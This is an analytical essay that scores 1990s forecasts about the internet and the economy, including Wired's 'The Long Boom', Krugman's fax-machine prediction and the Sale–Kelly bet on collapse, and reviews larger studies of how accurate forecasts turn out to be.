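Two of the three correct predictions were conservative. American consumers spent $7.7 billion online in 1998 and $17.3 billion in 1999, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Edition of Statistical Abstract Shows Boom in Internet Sales*, so online sales passed the forecast $10 billion in 1999, a year early. A later Census Bureau survey found that retailers alone sold $29 billion online in 2000, which was nearly three times the forecast. That was still only 0.9% of retail sales, so even sales far above the forecast gave no reason to expect online shopping to speed up the whole economy.

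Schwartz and Leyden deserve less credit for predicting the billion-transistor chip than the verdict suggests. Intel's Pentium II had 7.5 million transistors in 1997. Doubling every two years, the usual version of Moore's law, would bring that to 960 million in 2011, so they more or less took their date from a well-known trend. Intel reached a billion sooner, as Dunn (2022) points out in *The end of the Long Boom*.

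Dunn also counts videophones as a hit because the iPhone came out in 2007. That seems generous, since Apple didn't add video calls to the iPhone until 2010.

Bill Gates and the mobile-phone entrepreneur Craig McCaw backed Teledesic, which announced a network of 840 low-orbit satellites in 1994. It cut the plan to 288 in 1997 and gave up after two similar ventures, Iridium and Globalstar, had failed commercially. Starlink has since built a much larger network of this kind. Schwartz and Leyden were right that such a network could work, but they named the wrong company and were about twenty years early.

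"The Long Boom" looked right about Russia's economy in 2005, when it was growing at about 6% a year. But it also predicted "few reasons to fear a retrenchment", and Russia has since invaded Ukraine twice and lost much of its trade with the West.

Some forecasts not in the table did worse. Dunn lists Britain joining the euro in the early 2000s, China becoming democratic as it grew richer, and electric cars ending the age of oil in 2008. Oil instead reached a record price that year. The China forecast is another compound claim. China grew about as spectacularly as anyone predicted, but the Communist Party is still in charge.

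### The ten spoilers

A sidebar to the article listed ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short. People now share this list every year or so as an example of uncanny foresight. Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish 'Scary Accurate' Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* (2021) confirms that the list is genuine.

"The Long Boom" listed ten developments that could spoil its forecast: a new cold war between the United States and China, technology that fails to raise productivity, a Russia run by thieves or nationalists, the breakdown of European integration, climate change that disrupts the food supply, crime and terrorism, a surge in cancer caused by pollution, soaring energy prices, a plague, and a cultural backlash against progress.

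Dunn calls this part "spookily accurate", and the political scientist David Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, says basically all of the spoilers happened. They did happen in some form, but the original wording was stronger. The plague was supposed to kill upward of 200 million people, and Covid-19 killed perhaps 15 to 30 million. European integration was supposed to break down, but the European Union has grown from 15 members to 27, even after Britain left. Energy prices soared more than once, but the spoiler also required alternative sources to fail, and solar and wind power became cheap. No surge in cancer overwhelmed hospitals. Only the spoiler about Russia came true more or less as written.

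The list of exceptions also makes the main forecast conditional. "The world economy will double every twelve years" is a bold claim, but with "unless one of these ten things happens" added, its value depends on how likely those things are. The arithmetic is the same as for Metcalfe's ten reasons. If each spoiler had an independent 10% chance of happening by 2020, the boom had a 35% chance of avoiding all ten. At 20% each, it had an 11% chance. For the boom to have an even chance, each spoiler could have had at most about a 7% chance of happening in 23 years, which seems very low for an energy crisis or a quarrel between America and China.

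The spoilers weren't independent, which makes Schwartz and Leyden's scenario a little more likely. Turmoil in the Middle East, for example, tends to bring both terrorism and high oil prices, so a world that avoids one has a better chance of avoiding the other. But they never estimated these odds. Karpf complains about this and says they also didn't discuss how to prevent the spoilers. He compares the sidebar to mentioning, in an 11,000-word description of a picnic, that it might rain.

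The ten exceptions also made the forecast almost impossible to refute. Slow growth would have counted against it only if none of them had happened, and something resembling at least one was nearly certain to happen over two decades.

### "Not a flat out prediction"

Leyden thinks the article held up well. In a 2022 essay that Karpf quotes, he wrote that the "broad-stroke through lines of that story pretty much played out by 2020". He cited the growth in internet users from 25 million to 4 billion, in China's economy from under $1 trillion to $15 trillion, and in the Dow Jones share index from 5,000 to 30,000. He admitted that he had expected more progress on climate change and a landing on Mars. He added that all ten spoilers had appeared "in some form" but had not stopped the larger story.

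Karpf was astonished. He thinks forecasts are useful because they help forecasters recognize what should surprise them, and that people who adjust old predictions until they look correct learn nothing from them. He accepts that most of the technologies were plausible and thinks Schwartz and Leyden were wrong mainly about how people would behave. For instance, they expected Americans who were doing well to become more generous to those who weren't.

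Leyden's examples are real, and much of the article was about the growth of the internet. But none of them measures the economic growth it predicted. Share prices are a poor substitute, because they can rise when the economy is weak. Dunn attributes the long rise in British and American shares after 2009 mostly to central banks making money cheap, and notes that British productivity growth fell over the same period.

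By arguing that the spoilers didn't stop the boom, Leyden also gives up his best excuse for why the world grew at half the forecast rate. He can no longer say that the forecast was conditional and the condition failed.

His other defence is that the article was never meant as a forecast. Reinvent's *Writing on The Great Progression & Much More*, a page on Leyden's own site, calls it "not a flat out prediction but a positive story of what was now possible", but says a few paragraphs earlier that it "foretold" how the digital revolution would go. The article described the boom as a scenario, meaning one possible future, but scenario planners usually write several contrasting ones so that a company can check its plans against each. Schwartz and Leyden published one, with dates, under a headline with the words "We're facing". Karpf calls this kind of scenario a prediction with "built-in plausible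 deniability", which seems fair. It's reasonable to score the article as a forecast, without assuming much confidence in any single date.

### Krugman's six forecasts

Krugman began his article by reviewing the futurist Herman Kahn's list of innovations expected by 2000, and concluded that technology had mostly disappointed. He gave two reasons to expect more of the same. First, the usefulness of computers had not kept up with the enormous growth in their power. He thought word processors, for example, had hardly improved since the late 1980s. Second, the fast progress was confined to a small part of the economy, since information technology employed no more than 3% or 4% of American workers.

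His first reason is stronger, because a small industry can still greatly raise productivity if everyone else uses its products, as the electricity industry did.

A box beside the article had six forecasts. One contains two claims about the internet, so the table has seven rows. The productivity and jobs figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
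| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity growth drops sharply after its good year in 1997 | 1998 | It rose from about 2% to about 3% | Wrong |
| Inflation passes 3% | 1999 | Consumer prices rose 2.2% | Wrong |
| American triumphalism evaporates | 2000 or 2001 | Technology shares crashed and a recession followed | Partly right |
| The internet's growth slows drastically | 2005 | The number of users grew about fivefold | Wrong |
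| The internet's economic impact proves no greater than the fax machine's | 2005 | Still disputed | Wrong |
| Jobs in information technology turn down, and "information economy" sounds silly | 2008 | Jobs fell after 2000 but had passed their old peak by 2008 | Partly right |
| Oil or food prices bring a 1970s-style crunch | 2018 | Both soared in 2007 and 2008 | Right |

One right out of seven is a worse record than Schwartz and Leyden's, though with so few claims the difference doesn't mean much.

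Krugman thought 1997 was "a blip" for productivity, but it came near the start of the best decade for American productivity since the early 1970s. Econlib (2014) quotes him admitting that he had been sceptical about a coming productivity boom, "and I was wrong, OK?"

Inflation reached 3.4% in 2000, but that does little to support Krugman's forecast, because inflation fluctuates and will pass 3% sooner or later. He also expected rising wages to push prices up, and the main cause in 2000 was oil. His advice to "Sell bonds!" worked out better. Ten-year Treasury yields rose from about 5.5% in June 1998 to 6.7% in January 2000, so bond prices fell, although anyone who sold at once missed a rally in autumn 1998.

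The forecast about American confidence is hard to grade because it concerns a mood. Krugman wrote that a few technological setbacks or a mild recession would be enough to change it, and both arrived on time. US growth slowed to an annual rate of 1.4% in the last quarter of 2000, according to CBS News' *Internet Sales Booming*, and by the middle of 2001 the Nasdaq share index had lost more than half its value. But American productivity kept growing faster than Europe's for several more years, so part of the belief he was mocking had a good basis.

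The number of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs fell from about 2.9 million in 2000 to 2.8 million in 2002, then reached 3.3 million in 2008. The collapse of companies that had hired too many people caused this short decline, whereas Krugman had expected slower technical change to cause a lasting one.

Krugman's forecast about raw materials was his best. Oil reached $147 a barrel in July 2008, and world food prices rose by more than half in two years, so he was a better guide to 2008 than the prediction of the end of oil. But his forecast was fairly safe, because he had given it twenty years to come true and there had already been oil shocks in 1973, 1979 and 1990.

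### The fax machine

Krugman thought that most of the pairs of users that Metcalfe's law counts were worthless, because "most people have nothing to say to each other!" He therefore expected the internet's growth to slow drastically, and its economic impact to look no greater than the fax machine's by 2005 or so.

The first half of Krugman's prediction is defensible only in terms of percentage growth. The number of users was growing by more than 50% a year in 1998 and by only about 12% in 2005, but percentage growth falls as any market fills up. About 70 million people joined in 1998 and about 100 million in 2005, so a lack of conversation evidently wasn't putting people off. Krugman was right that most pairs of strangers have nothing to say to each other, but that doesn't matter much, because a person with a few dozen contacts and a search engine already has plenty of reason to go online.

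Krugman's account of the sentence has changed. In 2013 he said it came from a *New York Times Magazine* piece written as if from the year 2098, and so wasn't careful forecasting. After Snopes traced the sentence to *The Red Herring*, he said he must have dashed it off, and that he had been trying to be provocative "and got it wrong".

The second half has found defenders, including Joe Weisenthal. In BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine*, he gives the first claim "a total zero" but calls the second "completely defensible". He cites slow productivity growth in the internet era and a slowdown in software and hardware investment. He also points out that Krugman was responding to serious people who were predicting permanent booms in 1998, including the economist Rudi Dornbusch, who had done so in the *Wall Street Journal*.

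Snopes quotes Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner of *Freakonomics*, who noted in 2014 that Google, Amazon and Facebook were together worth over $700 billion, more than the yearly output of all but 18 countries. This isn't very good evidence against Krugman's forecast, because a company's market value reflects all the profits investors expect in the future, while a country's GDP is what it produces in one year. Some of those profits also came from business that newspapers and shops lost.

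### The boom that stopped

Both sides rely on the same productivity figures. American output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, and about 1.5% a year from 2004 to 2019. Nine years at the faster rate left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. This large gain lasted, although growth returned to its earlier rate.

Two economists made careful forecasts while the boom was still going on.

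Robert Gordon of Northwestern University doubted it. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), he broke down the 1.35-percentage-point rise in productivity growth from 1972–95 to 1995–99. He attributed 0.54 points to the business cycle, since productivity usually looks better when firms are busy, and the remaining 0.81 to a faster trend. All of that 0.81 came from factories making durable goods, mainly computers. He found no revival in the other 88% of the private economy, so he saw no evidence that using computers had sped up productivity growth.

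Gordon then compared computers with electricity, the car, indoor plumbing and other inventions of the late nineteenth century, and thought computers fell short. Much of what people did online replaced things they already did in other ways. Shops often built websites only to avoid losing customers to rivals, which added costs without adding sales. Some of the browsing also took place at work.

Brad DeLong of Berkeley was optimistic. In *Productivity Growth in the 2000s* (2002) he started from the falling price of computing. The yearly boost to the economy is roughly

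share of spending that goes on information technology × yearly fall in its price

If a country spends 5% of its income on computers and communications, and their price falls by 15% a year, this adds about 0.75 percentage points to annual growth. DeLong saw no technical reason for prices to stop falling. He also thought each price cut would lead people to spend more in total on these goods, which would raise their share of income and so their contribution to growth. He expected the fast productivity growth of the late 1990s to continue through the decade.

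For two or three years DeLong looked clearly right. If the boom had been largely cyclical, productivity growth should have slumped after the recession of 2001. Instead it was about 4% in 2002 and nearly as high in 2003, and much of the gain came from shops, wholesalers and other businesses that used computers. In 2003 Gordon published a paper called *Exploding Productivity Growth*. But growth then slowed, and it averaged only about 2% a year over the ten years from 2002. The weak point in DeLong's reasoning seems to have been the spending share, which stopped rising. The slowdown in technology investment that Weisenthal cites is consistent with that.

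Gordon was therefore wrong about the next four years but right about the fifteen after that. His argument about how people used computers held up better than his calculations about the business cycle.

Krugman said the internet's small impact would be clear "by 2005 or so", but that was about the worst year he could have picked. The boom had lasted a decade by then, and few people knew it was over. Most of the evidence his defenders use came later.

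It is also unclear how much of the boom the internet caused. Making faster chips raised productivity whether or not anyone connected them to a network. The Census Bureau counted 94% of American e-commerce in 2000 as trade between businesses, and much of that ran over private ordering systems older than the Web. The internet itself may have contributed rather little by 2005, but even a small part of a 14% gain is probably more than the fax machine contributed, so Krugman's claim as written still seems wrong.

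### Krugman's defence and the missing benefits

In a 2023 column, Krugman conceded that his forecast about the internet petering out was wrong, but defended the rest. He compared growth over successive 25-year periods in output per hour and total factor productivity, which measures how much output an economy gets from its labour and capital combined. Neither shows a great boom after the rise of the internet. "By the numbers", he wrote, the sceptics had won "hands down". He suggested comparing broadband with the washing machine. About one in five American households had a washing machine around 1920, and nearly all had one, or could use one, by 1970.

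Krugman wins the argument over whether the internet did less than electricity or plumbing, but that was Gordon's claim. Krugman claimed that it did no more than the fax machine. The internet could have done less than the washing machine and still have done much more than the fax machine.

The obvious objection is that GDP leaves out many of the internet's benefits because they are free. Erik Brynjolfsson, co-author of the "Cyberbalkans" paper, and two colleagues tried to measure these benefits in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019). They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answer for search engines was $17,530.

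Krugman agrees that official figures understate progress, citing his own enjoyment of concerts on YouTube, but he replies that they always have. GDP didn't directly measure the fall in infant deaths that came with better sanitation, or the cleaner air after 1970. People would presumably demand far more than the amount of their water bill to give up running water. Unmeasured benefits can therefore explain the slowdown only if they grew faster after 2004 than before, and he doubts that they did.

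Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested this more directly in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). If the missing growth were hidden in free digital services, the slowdown should have been worst in the countries that used them most. Syverson found no such pattern across dozens of countries. He also calculated that the slowdown had reduced US output by about $3 trillion a year by 2015, well above the estimates available at the time for the value of free services. Brynjolfsson's later figure for search, multiplied by the adult population, would be large enough to cover that loss. But people already had search engines in 2004, so most of that value existed before the slowdown began.

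The same kind of calculation shows how much unmeasured growth the Long Boom would need. If the US economy had grown by 4% a year after 2000, it would have been more than 40% larger in 2019 than the statistics show. To make up the difference, unmeasured benefits would have to be worth roughly $28,000 a year to every American, on top of whatever the statistics had always missed.

American output per hour has grown by about 2% a year since 2019, faster than in the decade before the pandemic but much more slowly than from 1995 to 2004. Some people see the start of another boom. The commentator seriouslymarvin argues in *Missing productivity* that the acceleration began years before AI language models and is much broader than AI. Krugman (2026) notes in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* that electrification also took decades to raise productivity, but he thinks the early end of the computer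 boom deserves equal attention.

If part of the recent improvement turns out to be a delayed effect of the internet, Gordon's long-run pessimism will look somewhat less justified. But it would do little to support Schwartz and Leyden's forecast, because its 25 years ended in 2022.

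## Kirkpatrick Sale against Kevin Kelly, 1995: a 25-year bet on collapse

Kirkpatrick Sale expected industrial civilisation to collapse, almost the opposite of what Schwartz and Leyden forecast in "The Long Boom". He had written *Rebels Against the Future*, a history of the Luddites, English workers who smashed machines in the early 1800s because the new factories threatened their living. On 6 March 1995, two years before *Wired* published "The Long Boom", the magazine's executive editor, Kevin Kelly, got Sale to name a year for the collapse and three conditions that would define it, and each man staked $1,000. Schwartz and Leyden never had to set such terms for their forecast.

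### An interview in Greenwich Village

Sale began the year by smashing an IBM PC with a sledgehammer at an event in New York, according to a *Wired* article by Steven Levy that JL reposted. Kelly had spent most of a decade travelling in Asia, where he saw towns without toilets and villages without metal, and he thought Sale was romanticising that kind of life. He went to Sale's apartment to interview him and brought a cheque in his pocket.

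Sale's book said that industrial civilisation would crumble "within not more than a few decades". Kelly asked him to name a year. In CounterPunch's *2020*, Sale recalls that he had given "absolutely no thought as to when" and blurted out 2020 because it sounded far away and reminded him of an eye test.

Kelly then asked how anyone would be able to tell. Sale gave three measures on the spot, which Elon University records in full:

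- **Economy:** the dollar, the yen and the mark become worthless, with a slump many times worse than the Depression.
- **Conflict:** the poorest fifth of society rises in rebellion, and poor countries rise against rich ones.
- **Environment:** the ozone hole makes Australia unlivable, and new diseases do the same to Africa south of the Sahara.

In Elon University's transcript of the exchange, Kelly bet Sale that in 2020 "we're not even close to the kind of disaster you describe". He defined that disaster as a convergence of a collapse of the world's currencies, serious fighting between rich and poor, and "environmental disasters of some significant size". After Sale wrote a cheque, Kelly called the bet "easy money".

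Sale had barely $1,000 in the bank, but he reasoned that if he was right, nobody would be collecting bets in 2020, and if he was wrong, the dollar would have lost much of its value anyway. By 2020, $1,000 bought only about what $590 had bought in 1995. We can infer very little about his confidence from his willingness to bet, since even a win would have paid him in worthless money. A bet on collapse works better when the optimist pays at once and the pessimist promises to repay a larger sum if the world survives.

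### Patrick's ruling

Both cheques went to William Patrick, who had edited books by both men and kept the cheques in a filing cabinet for 25 years. In May 2020 Kelly and Sale agreed that Patrick would pick the winner, and Kelly suggested waiting until the last day of the year. Kelly (2021) prints Patrick's ruling of 31 December in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*. Patrick scored the bet round by round, like a boxing match.

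Kelly won the economic round easily. The pandemic had put people out of work, but the Dow Jones share index had just reached 30,000 and the major currencies were steady.

Sale won the environmental round. Patrick listed fires, floods, rising seas, the worst hurricane season and the warmest year on record. He thought it hard to deny that the world was at least "close to" a global disaster.

Patrick called the round on conflict "a toughie". China and India had grown much richer, which counted against a revolt of the poor. But he also considered the role of economic unrest in terrorism and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the riots and armed protesters in America. He scored the round a toss-up "with an edge to Kirk".

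Sale was therefore slightly ahead when the three disasters were judged separately, but he lost the bet because "convergence" required all three. Patrick called the result "a squeaker, and not much cause for celebration".

Patrick told Levy he had a lot of sympathy for Sale's point of view, and he avoided Facebook and smartphones. He is therefore unlikely to have favoured Kelly, though his views may help explain why the ruling was so close.

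Kelly had sent Patrick a four-page defence. He thought the economic prediction was about as wrong as it could be. On conflict, he argued that the gap between rich and poor had widened in many countries without causing uprisings, probably because most of the poor had become less poor. He granted that the environmental prediction was half true, with Covid-19 the best evidence for it, but thought the speed of the vaccines showed that civilisation was working. His weakest point was that a disaster seven billion people didn't notice would be a strange one, since people carry on with their lives through real disasters. His best point was that Sale might be right about the next 25 years, but "that is a different bet".

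Sale changed his mind more than once about whether he had lost. In a book published in January 2020, he admitted that he was wrong, "But … not by much." A year later, during the pandemic, he told Patrick that he could not accept that he had lost, because the "clear trajectory of disasters" was bringing the world closer to his prediction. Kelly called him "a cad". Karpf reports in *the two bets* that Sale took a year to admit defeat and eventually agreed to send a cheque to the Long Now Foundation, a group Kelly is involved with that promotes long-term thinking.

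Kelly had also offered Sale double or nothing on a collapse by 2045, but Sale, who was 83, did not accept. With the offer, Kelly made new forecasts for 2045, including that poverty and war between nations would both be rare. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the American and Israeli attack on Iran are early evidence against the forecast about war, but 2045 is still 19 years away.

### Three disasters at once

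A forecast that several things will all happen is a joint forecast, and it is nearly always less likely than it sounds. Call the three disasters A, B and C. Then

P(all three) = P(A) × P(B, if A happens) × P(C, if A and B happen)

If no disaster affected the chance of another and each was 50% likely, Sale's chance of winning was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. For him to have an even chance, each disaster would have had to be about 79% likely. Someone who thought each was 50% likely should have demanded that Kelly stake $7,000 against his own $1,000, but Sale accepted equal stakes. Patrick thought Sale had been naive to agree on the spot to terms that only the worst case could satisfy.

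Sale could reply that the disasters are not independent. He wrote in CounterPunch that the crises are "interrelated so tightly" that one failure would cause several more, and he expected economic collapse to set off the revolt. That is a sensible argument, and it can change the answer a lot:

| How the disasters are related (each has a 50% chance) | Chance of all three |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | 12.5% |
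| A raises the chance of B to 80%, and the two together raise C to 80% | 32% |
| They always happen together or not at all | 50% |
| A prevents C | 0% |

The last row makes some sense, because a deep slump closes factories and grounds aircraft, which slows some kinds of environmental damage. Global carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5% in 2020, when much of the world economy stopped for a few weeks.

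The chance of all three disasters happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, however closely they are linked. For Sale, the least likely was surely the currency collapse, which required three of the world's strongest currencies to become worthless. In the Depression, which he was using as a comparison, the dollar gained buying power because American prices fell by about a quarter. If the currency collapse had a 5% chance, Sale had at most a 5% chance of winning, even if the other two disasters were certain.

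Metcalfe's ten reasons were persuasive because any one of them would have been enough to bring down the network. Sale needed all three of his conditions to be met, so each one he added made the collapse easier to picture but the bet harder to win.

### Close to what?

Patrick described himself as an originalist, working from the words on the page. Different words would have given different results.

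| Reading of the bet | Economy | Conflict | Environment | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three happen as Sale described them | No | No | No | Kelly, easily |
| The world comes close to all three (Patrick) | No | Perhaps | Yes | Kelly, narrowly |
| The world comes close to at least two | No | Perhaps | Yes | Sale, narrowly |
| Things get worse after 1995 (Karpf) | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |

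The blogger Rad Geek (2021), in *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad*, defends the first reading and calls Patrick's attempt to split the decision silly. More than 25 million people were living in Australia and 1.3 billion in Africa, so neither place was unlivable, and nothing between 1995 and 2020 came close to a worldwide revolt of the poor. This verdict on what Sale said is hard to fault, because his predictions were wrong on all three measures.

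But Kelly had weakened the environmental condition himself when he summed up the bet, replacing unlivable continents with "environmental disasters of some significant size", which happen in most years. He also made the bet harder to win than he needed to by claiming that the world would be "not even close" to collapse. If he had bet only that the collapse would not happen, Patrick would have had very little to decide. Kelly later called "close" a poor word for a bet and "100% arbitrary".

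Kelly explained that by "not close" he had meant that nobody would be perplexed by what they saw. Patrick plainly was perplexed. He rejected "not even close" as a description of the environment and doubted that it fit conflict, so by his ruling Sale's forecast failed and Kelly had also been too confident.

One could argue that Kelly was right about the convergence. If the disasters have to converge, the world is only as close to convergence as it is to the most distant of them, and Patrick put the currency collapse "way back in the pack". But Kelly was too confident that the result would be obvious, and he admits that what he had taken for an easy win "turned out to be not so obvious".

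Karpf prefers to ask whether the world got better or worse after 1995, since Kelly had said he was betting on his optimism. He thinks inequality, instability and environmental disasters all got worse. Rad Geek replies that poverty and inequality fell worldwide. Both can be right about inequality, which rose within many countries while the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed. In late 2019 Sale cited 65 countries at war and $247 trillion of debt, but those figures don't show whether things had got worse without the 1995 figures for comparison. His temperature evidence does show a change, because the ten hottest years on record had all come since 2005.

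Neither man bet that the world would be worse off in some ways, which is a much safer forecast than collapse.

Both men's versions of the bet also shifted over the years, each in his own favour. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) includes an account by Kelly in which the third condition is environmental problems that "render whole continents unlivable". That is close to Sale's description, but much harder to meet than the wording Kelly had offered. In his 2019 version, Sale included global warming and melting ice packs among the things he had listed in 1995. Neither is in Elon University's transcript of his answer, in which he blamed the ozone hole and deforestation. Because the interview had been printed, Patrick did not have to rely on either man's memory of the bet.

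### What the bet tested

Sale's prediction failed even without the 2020 date, which he made up under pressure and which nothing in his argument specifically supported. His book had already predicted a crash in "not more than a few decades, perhaps sooner", before Kelly questioned him. Read generously as thirty years, that period ended in 2025 with industrial civilisation still in place. Ecosophia's *Not the Monthly Post*, which is sympathetic to Sale, holds that a strong case can be made against endless material growth, and that his fatal step was to conclude that a crash would come soon.

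Sale's reasoning about the ozone hole was weak even in 1995. Governments had agreed by treaty in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that caused it, so Australia could become unlivable from ozone loss only if the treaty failed. The treaty worked, and the ozone layer has slowly begun to recover. Kelly concludes more generally that Sale misjudged "our capacity to deal with" problems, not the problems themselves. Stoll made a similar mistake about the Web's defects, but protecting the ozone layer required governments to act because there were no customers to pay for it. Karpf adds that when people raise an alarm and governments respond, the improvement doesn't prove that the alarm was foolish.

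Kelly's forecast was also the baseline, that industrial society would continue. Anyone who predicted this in 1995 would have won the bet, whatever they thought about technology, and another 25 years of survival is weak evidence about the odds of a rare catastrophe.

The bet is even weaker evidence about computers, although Sale's hostility to them was why Kelly had sought him out. All three conditions concern industrial society as a whole. Patrick remarked that environmental problems have far more to do with older industrial technology than with information technology, which he thought might be the only hope of a solution. Sale connected the two because he believed that modern technology lets people do the same bad things faster, but the conditions could not test that belief. Currencies can collapse and forests can burn with or without an internet, and the bet would probably have come out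 the same way if nobody had invented the Web.

Kelly modeled his bet on a more precise one. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would not rise over ten years, and he won $576.07. Nobody had to argue about what "close" meant. In Baer and colleagues, Kelly credits that bet with transforming the environmental movement by casting doubt on the idea that resources were running out. Yet Karpf reports that when economists later tested every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, they found that Ehrlich would have won 63% of the time. Simon was lucky with his decade, but the bet's exact wording made his win look like proof that he was right.

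Kelly and Sale could have bet on employment, which was closer to their disagreement. In the interview they argued about work, which Sale believed computers were taking from people, and the US government counts jobs every month. About 80% of Americans aged 25 to 54 were employed in 1995. The share was slightly higher in February 2020, the month before the cheques came due, but the COVID-19 pandemic had reduced it to about 76% by December, when Patrick ruled. If Sale had bet that the share would fall, he would have been behind in February but ahead when Patrick ruled.

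## What larger samples of forecasts show

Julian Simon won his bet on metal prices in a decade that happened to suit him. The eight cases from the 1990s could mislead in a similar way, because people remember those forecasts largely for how they turned out. Suppose 1,000 writers each make five yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin. On average, about 31 of them will get all five right and about 31 will get all five wrong. Readers who know only those 62 will think half of them were wise and half were foolish, and may look for differences in their reasoning that don't exist.

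Several collections of forecasts were compiled without regard to how the forecasts turned out. However, the collections about the 1990s internet have not been graded for accuracy, and the graded ones are mostly about other subjects.

### 244 statements without grades

The 2002 study by Book and Frontani comes closest to a fair sample of the period. They and their students at Elon University searched a news database for "Internet" together with words such as "predict" and "forecast". They concentrated on the *New York Times* and *Wired*, and added Negroponte's *Being Digital*. They collected 244 statements, mostly from 1993 to 1995.

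They sorted the statements into the four types that Ithiel de Sola Pool had used for 186 predictions about the telephone: use, social change, both, and anything else. The mix was similar for the two technologies, though a somewhat larger share of the internet statements were about use. The statements were fairly easy to sort, and agreement between coders was 89% to 100% at each stage.

One of the statements that Book and Frontani considered impossible to measure was Negroponte's forecast that software agents would assemble a personal newspaper. Some people had used software this way by 2002, but Negroponte never said how many would have to do so for the forecast to be correct.

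The typical published forecast of the period was probably much vaguer than Stoll's or Metcalfe's, as their refusal to grade such statements suggests, and its author ran little risk of being wrong. Only 5 of the 89 claims in the tables on the eight cases are too vague to score, partly because some forecasters became famous for being specific and partly because anyone choosing claims to grade tends to pick ones that can be scored.

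Book and Frontani still conclude that "The successful predictions far outweigh what is absent", but they did not grade the predictions, so this is only an impression. Their list of what is absent is more useful, because a hit rate counts only what people predicted and cannot reveal what they missed. Nobody in the sample of 244 statements foresaw the financial crisis of the US Postal Service, the boom in parcel delivery or the fall in companies' long-distance phone bills, though people outside the sample may have. Book and Frontani also found little about online advertising, which Justin Hall was already worrying about in 1995.

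A later collection, Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, is far larger. Janna Anderson and 65 undergraduates gathered more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. The database is very good for finding who said what, and in what words. It is less good for estimating the share of predictions that came true, even if someone graded every statement, because fame influenced this sample too. According to Elon University, the team began by listing 200 "Internet personalities" and searching for their names, and recorded other people's predictions when they came across them.

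Between 2005 and 2011, Elon University and the Pew Research Center also asked experts what they expected by 2020. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reviews their answers on eight topics. It reports that 81% agreed that the internet would enhance human intelligence, and 72% that it would make governments, businesses and other institutions significantly more efficient and responsive. The experts were almost evenly split on whether technology companies would protect users from government interference, with 51% expecting that they would. They agreed most on two hopeful claims about effects that are very hard to score.

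These percentages show how many experts agreed with a prediction, not how likely they thought it was. If every expert thinks an event is 60% likely, all of them may agree that it will happen, so nobody can check calibration from the share who agreed. The experts also chose whether to take part. Most of those whom Vogels and colleagues interviewed in 2020 had been on the side that looked right by then, so the interviews may overrepresent successful forecasts, some of which could have been lucky. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future was an exception. He had argued that the internet could make people smarter, and said he had "entirely missed" its effect on emotion.

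### American forecasts from 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions about technology and its effects with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so.

General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all. This makes Metcalfe's failure less surprising, since knowing a lot about networks was not a good reason to trust a forecast about them. Experts do seem to have been more accurate than psychics, though neither group did well in Tuerkheimer and Vyse's (1997) comparison.

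Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. A sceptic like Stoll therefore could not count on being right just by expecting things to stay the same, nor could an enthusiast just by expecting everything to change.

The finding most relevant to the 1990s is that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself. The same pattern appears in the five tables that separate these kinds of claim, which cover Stoll, Barlow and Lessig, the "Magna Carta", Rheingold and "The Long Boom". Only 3 of the 19 scorable claims about effects came fully true, on time or late, compared with 17 of the 32 claims about technology and use.

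That gap is less certain than it looks, because effect claims are often "partly right". If partly right claims count as right, the figures become 10 of 19 and 22 of 32, or 53% and 69%. The gap is still probably real, because Wise found one in the same direction for a different period and different machines.

### The hundred innovations of 1967

In their book *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel grade all 100.

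Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes Albright's method in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). Eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The forecast of satellite broadcasts directly to homes rated very well. Forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

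Albright's rule was stricter than it sounds. A rating of 2 means that the innovation had arrived, and 3 means "not yet". If seven judges gave a forecast 2 and one gave it 3, the average would be

(7 × 2 + 3) / 8 = 2.125

and the forecast would fail, although seven of the eight judges thought it had come true. A simple majority vote might have passed more than 45%.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, but accuracy was not much above 50% in any of the other eight fields, which included transport, health and defence. Albright attributes the difference to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computing was steadily getting more powerful and cheaper, and lower costs let more people experiment with it, which kept the trend going.

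This supports the explanation that falling costs made Negroponte's and Gates's products easier to predict. Their hit rates on gadgets are therefore less impressive than the same rates would be in medicine or transport. But Kahn and Wiener's list covered innovations, so their 80% gives no reason to trust predictions of world harmony from people in computing.

Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on the list. If that means a probability of about 92.5% for each innovation, and 45% came true, their Brier score was

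0.45 × (1 − 0.925)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.925)² ≈ 0.47

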